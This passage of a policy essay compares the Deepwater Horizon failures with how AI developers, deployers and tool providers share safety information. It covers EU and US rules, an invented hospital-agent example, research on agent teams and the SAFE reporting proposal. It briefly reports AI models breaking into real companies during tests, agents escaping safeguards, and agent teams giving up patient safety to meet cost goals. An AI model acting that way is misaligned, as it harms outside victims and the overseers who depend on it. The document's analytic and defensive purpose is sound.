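Article 53 contains the most important duty for an ordinary AI product. It requires a developer to give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, the technical requirements for building it into a product, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines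 since August 2026.

Annex XII does not list test results or known failures, although the separate file that developers of the most powerful models must keep for regulators has to include test results. A deployer could make a good case that a serious failure is one of the limits that Article 53 requires the developer to explain, but it would not need to argue this if Annex XII listed failed tests. Free, openly licensed models are also exempt from this duty to explain limits, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

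The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its documentation form marks which items go to companies building on the model and which go only to regulators. Developers that sign the code also promise to give those companies further information on request, normally within 14 days, if the companies need it to understand the model or meet their legal duties. This could be very useful to a small deployer that knows what to ask.

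Article 25 adds a requirement for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The system's maker and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the suppliers will provide. This is the only one of these rules that clearly covers tool providers, although it exempts most free, open-source tools. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

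The postponement also delays one of the few duties to pass information back up the supply chain. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must report a serious incident immediately to the system's maker, and then to the authorities. The maker might still not tell the developer of the underlying model. For products that are not high-risk, the Act largely leaves it to contracts and goodwill whether developers learn of failures.

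### What the law requires companies to tell governments

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice sets a deadline of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm.

California's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. California also requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Stelling and colleagues note that the penalty for a breach can reach $1 million, but that it is unclear what counts as a breach.

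California's narrow definition of an incident covers events such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests probably fall outside it, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done. Anthropic disclosed them anyway, but another developer might have told only the victims.

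Neither state's reporting rule requires a developer to warn the companies that use its model. California can keep the reports confidential, and will publish only anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. A deployer could therefore keep using a model for months after the state learns of a serious incident involving it. Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to report, and some details could help attackers. But a deployer can usually do without those details if it knows that the incident happened, which versions of the model it affects and whether to stop using them.

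## What the Macondo case teaches AI companies, and where the comparison fails

The most useful lessons from Macondo are practical ones about test reports, warning notices and phone calls. AI companies could adopt most of them at little cost. Some fit AI poorly, because BP hired its contractors and worked beside them, while an AI developer may not know which companies depend on its model.

### Six lessons from specific failures

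Halliburton had three failed foam tests and sent BP the results of one, without saying what counted as a pass. AI developers should give deployers the results of the tests their models failed as well as those they passed, and state the pass mark for each. A hospital that learns a model scored 82 percent on a medical safety test can do little with that number unless it knows whether the pass mark was 80 or 99. The developer should also choose the pass mark before running the test. Halliburton called its April 18 result a pass but never told investigators what standard it had used.

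Test results also go out of date. Halliburton did not run a foam stability test on the exact recipe it pumped. Marine Link reported that Transocean's investigators also criticised people on the rig for changing the monitoring set-up partway through the pressure test without a proper review. AI products change more often than wells do, and Hopkins and colleagues point out that a deployer may be unable to reverse the effects of a developer's update without switching to another supplier. A deployer should therefore repeat its safety tests when the model, the tools or the use changes. A hospital that has tested an assistant for booking appointments needs new tests before it lets the assistant order drugs, even if the software is the same.

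Transocean titled its fullest warning about the Sedco 711 "Loss of Well Control During Upper Completion", which gave drillers little reason to open it. "Barrier failed after passing its test" would have been better, because any crew could face that danger. An AI company that finds a fault in its scheduling product should likewise write "agent repeats an action when the confirmation is late" at the top of the notice and put the product's name further down.

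The manager who was supposed to forward Transocean's first advisory was on vacation, and nobody noticed because nobody was expecting a reply. Each company in an AI supply chain should name a person who must read and answer safety notices, and a stand-in for when that person is away. It would be better for the sender to ask whether the recipient's product could have the same problem, and whether anyone has checked, than to rely on a button marked "I have read this", which would prove very little.

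During the negative pressure test, no rule required the men on the rig to call shore about a strange reading. Vidrine did discuss the reading with Hafle, but the crew did not have to wait for Hafle's agreement before continuing. An AI company should decide beforehand which results are strange enough to need a call, who takes the call, and what has to stop until that person is satisfied. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda written with industry and government experts, similarly recommends that companies settle who can take disruptive steps such as disabling an application, and suggests practising with simulated incidents that involve both developers and deployers.

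BP's engineers accepted a dozen risks to the cement job without considering them together. In an AI supply chain, the deployer is usually best placed to look at the whole system, because it chooses the model and tools and knows what they are for. It will still miss some risks. Hopkins and colleagues explain that a company generally knows its direct suppliers but may not know how those suppliers are connected further back. For example, a deployer might adapt a model with data that the developer had already used in training, which could make the model overconfident about that data. The deployer would have no reason to look for the problem unless the developer told it what the training data contained.

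### An invented example: a hospital's ordering agent

This example is invented. A hospital uses an AI agent that reads doctors' notes and orders drugs for patients. A developer supplies the model, and a tool provider runs the service that sends each order to the pharmacy. Each of them knows one fact that looks harmless:

- The developer knows that when a tool doesn't reply, the model usually sends the request again. This is often helpful, because connections fail.
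- The hospital knows that its agent waits 20 seconds for a reply and then treats the request as failed. It chose a short wait so that nurses would not be held up.
- The tool provider knows that at busy times its confirmation can arrive more than 20 seconds after the order has gone through. Human customers see the word "pending" and wait.

Together, these facts mean that the agent will sometimes order the same dose twice. The service accepts both orders, since a patient may really need two doses. Suppose the hospital places 1,000 orders a day, 1 percent of confirmations take longer than 20 seconds, and the model repeats 90 percent of unanswered requests:

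1,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 9 duplicate orders a day

The hospital knows the first number, the tool provider the second and the developer the third, so none of them could do this calculation alone. Pharmacists would catch some of the duplicates, but a patient could still get a double dose. The problem is easy to fix once somebody knows about it. The agent gives each order an ID and reuses it when repeating a request, so the service can discard the copy.

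Each company should pass on a record that takes about a minute to read:

| Entry | Developer | Hospital | Tool provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | Action repeated or lost | Action repeated or lost | Action repeated or lost |
| What happens | Model resends a request that gets no reply | Agent stops waiting after 20 seconds | Confirmation can arrive long after the order goes through |
| Test and pass mark | Model retries at least 85 of 100 unanswered requests | No timeouts in 500 trial orders | 99% of confirmations within 20 seconds |
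| Result | Passed, with 90 | Passed, with none | Passed, with 99% |
| Not tested | Tools that place orders or make payments | Busy times | AI agents as customers |
| Test again if | The model changes | The model, tool, waiting time or use changes | The software changes or traffic grows |
| Who must reply within five working days | Hospital's safety lead | Safety contacts at the other two companies | Hospital's safety lead |
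| Whom to call about an odd result | Duty engineer, who can restore the previous model | Duty pharmacist, who can switch off the agent | Service desk, which can hold orders |

All three companies passed their own tests. The danger is easiest to see in the entries for what they did not test and in the 20-second figure that appears in two of the records. The hazard entry is the hardest to fill in because a company has to imagine what its product might do when combined with another company's. A shared list of hazards would help, since the tool provider could choose "action repeated or lost" without knowing anything about the model.

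A real product would involve many more facts. A hundred facts can form 161,700 groups of three (100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6), too many for any safety lead to check by reading. The hospital would also need to test the whole agent under realistic conditions. A trial at the busiest hour of the day would probably have produced duplicate orders even if the companies had exchanged no records. The records would still help the hospital choose which conditions to test and know whom to call when someone finds a duplicate.

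### Whether more information would have helped at Macondo

A good objection to this is that people at Macondo did not act on the warnings they already had, so it is unclear why more warnings would have made a difference. The Los Angeles Times' *Tests before Deepwater Horizon explosion showed faulty cement, panel says* (2010) reported that BP had a failed cement result before the job, and the National Academies traced the blowout to the decision to carry on despite the pressure test.

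The cement result is weak evidence for this objection, because nobody at BP seems to have recognised it as a failure. BP's engineers might also have ignored a plain statement that the foam had failed three tests, but Halliburton never gave them one.

The pressure test supports the objection much better, because the men could already see the reading. They needed a firm rule for when to stop more than they needed another report. AI companies can have the same problem. Anthropic already had evidence of the break-ins in its logs, so more logs would not have helped.

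A warning therefore needs a consequence. In the invented example, the software should stop the hospital from switching on the agent until the hospital's safety lead has answered every open record.

### How teams of AI agents overlook danger

Experiments on teams of AI agents now provide some evidence for having a safety lead. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks. In November, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined why this happens and how to prevent it.

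In one experiment, Claude models wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

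The researchers had made these goals incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal. The average cost would then be at least:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models and compared the share of sepsis cases caught.

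With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. But when the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a company cannot predict how safely a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the same team on a different job.

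Srinivasan and colleagues put much of the gap in the sepsis task down to diffusion of responsibility, which means that each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team remained after taking these behaviours into account:

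| Arrangement | Advantage over an ordinary team (points) | Advantage remaining (points) | Share explained by the behaviours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

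The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a set of requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Having both was the most reliable arrangement, but on the news task Opus 4.6 was still about 8 points behind a single agent. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems.

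The researchers think the document just made each agent more cautious about its own part. It did not make agents test more or find more problems. Written requirements can evidently help in this way, but they did not get anyone to check the finished program.

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is fairly strong in the sepsis task and weaker in the news task, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The calculation also cannot prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because a team that tests more may be more careful in other ways. A further set of consulting-proposal tasks produced a clear gap with Opus 4.1 but smaller ones with most other models. All the models were Anthropic's, two of the four authors work there, and its fellowship programme supported the research.

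The results apply directly to a company that deploys a team of agents, but they are only suggestive for a chain of companies. The agents shared a goal and a workspace and had no trade secrets or lawsuits to worry about, yet they overlooked dangers that a single agent would have dealt with. This fits the idea that dividing work can hide a hazard even when nobody conceals anything. But the experiment had no equivalent of profit or fear of liability, which both mattered a great deal at Macondo.

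The remedy is also harder for companies to copy, because a hospital's safety lead cannot rewrite the developer's model the way the agents' safety lead could repair anyone's work. The hospital can still refuse to use the model, and its contracts should entitle it to the information it needs to decide.

### Where the comparison with Macondo fails

The workers on the Deepwater Horizon came from 13 companies, and BP could have called them all into one room. A popular AI model may have many thousands of deployers, too many for its developer to contact individually, and few would read every notice the developer sent. The developer would need to ask customers what they use the model for and send each warning to those it concerns, which is another reason to label warnings by hazard.

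Passing on safety information is harder still with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer may have no contract with the people using its model, no list of their names and no way to withdraw a faulty copy. It can post a warning where people download the model, but many will never go back to look. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that organisations can inspect and adapt open systems for themselves. Deployers with the necessary experts do benefit from this, and they can also keep using a version they have tested. But a model's weights do not contain a list of the tests it failed, so the developer still needs to publish one.

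Another difference is that Halliburton's results concerned one cement job on one well, while AI models and their uses keep changing. Gekker and colleagues note that a weakness found in an AI system today may be irrelevant within months, so they recommend sharing information quickly, even if it is incomplete. Each record should also include the version of the system it covers.

Setting pass marks is a bigger problem. The pass mark for a negative pressure test comes from physics, because a sealed well shows zero pressure. No comparable rule determines how many wrong orders are acceptable from an AI agent, and the limit for a hospital ordering drugs would differ from the limit for a stationery shop. A developer can report its own pass mark, but each deployer has to set one for its own use. In this respect, AI tests are more like Halliburton's foam tests, for which the industry also had no numerical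 limit.

Even a perfect score can mislead. If an agent makes no mistakes in a number of independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as roughly:

3 ÷ number of trials

After 500 trial orders with no timeouts, the hospital in the invented example could rule out timeout rates above about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, but a rate just under that limit would still mean about 6 timeouts a day. The limit also assumes that the trials resemble normal use, and the hospital had not tested at busy times.

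Some differences favour AI companies. Nobody could take the cement back out of Macondo and start again, but a developer can often restore an earlier version of a model within its own service. A deployer can run the same test thousands of times. Software can also keep a complete record of what an agent did, whereas some of the rig's data was lost when the rig sank. AI companies therefore have less excuse for not checking a doubtful result.

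### Sharing sensitive information at different levels

A detailed account of how a model escaped its safeguards could help somebody make it happen again, whereas telling the Deepwater Horizon's crew about the cement would not have helped anyone attack the rig. The account might also reveal how the developer trains its models. These are reasonable grounds for withholding some details, but a company can also use them as an excuse to withhold everything.

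Gekker and colleagues recommend tiered access, in which different groups receive different amounts of detail under enforceable rules about its use. One workable arrangement would be:

| Group | What it would receive |
| --- | --- |
| The public | The hazard, the affected versions and whether anyone suffered harm |
| Deployers and tool providers | The above, with test results, pass marks, precautions and a contact |
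| Regulators and approved investigators | The above, with full logs and the method that caused the failure |

Most deployers could protect themselves with the middle level. To keep orders from going out twice, the hospital does not need to know how the developer trained its model.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information sharing as the second most important priority for AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which supplied the environments in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that several of their recommendations could bring Irregular business, but they do not name information sharing as one of them.

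The most detailed proposal of 2026 is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance put forward in August. The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia and Cisco. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for learning from incidents and near misses, and compares it to NASA's system for aviation. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), developers, deployers and tool providers could all take part. They would preserve evidence such as prompts and tool calls, and meet these deadlines:

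- Organisations affected by an incident would hear about it as soon as possible.
- SAFE would receive a confidential report within four business days.
- The public would get a preliminary report within 30 days, where appropriate.
- An update on repairs would follow within 90 days.

Cybersecurity Dive adds that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.

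The draft covers cases like Anthropic's break-ins. Under it, "believing that an environment was simulated may explain an incident", but the incident must still be reported. A reporting deadline does little good until someone notices the incident, and Anthropic took up to three months to notice. A duty to review logs from risky tests would have helped the victims more.

One of the proposal's best features is that it includes near misses. In Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the security specialist Jacob Krell explains that the usual system for reporting software flaws does not suit AI agents, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent misbehaves. He expects the most valuable reports to be about agents that tried to cross a boundary and failed, since companies rarely publish these. The Sedco 711 incident was valuable for the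 same reason. Companies would still have to agree on what to report, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident.

SAFE also has important gaps. It concentrates on security, so it probably wouldn't cover duplicate drug orders. OpenAI and Anthropic are not members, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios reports that SAFE gives companies no formal legal protection when they disclose something damaging. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but companies can easily support a voluntary scheme before they have anything embarrassing to report. Fear of liability limited what BP, Transocean and Halliburton told investigators, and AI companies will have similar fears.

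Confidentiality risks keeping useful lessons inside the group. A pilot writing for CircleID proposes that SAFE keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company that had the incident could point out dangers in publishing but would not decide alone. This safeguard is sensible because a company with reason to hide a failed test is a poor judge of whether others need to know about it.

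The US government's efforts have moved slowly or dealt with a different problem. In February 2026, a planned centre for sharing information about AI security was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). In July, the White House announced a group that would bring AI developers together with providers of essential services (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The group covers flaws that AI finds in other software, which is useful to a hospital's security staff but would not tell them how their own agent might fail. Experts thought the government had promised too much with Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for such flaws, though the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to repair first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse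 faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

By November a presidential task force was discussing national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) noted that developers had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. The task force also discussed how providers of critical services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that underpins how US businesses share information about digital threats was due to expire in December. If Congress lets it lapse, companies will have another legal reason to keep warnings to themselves.
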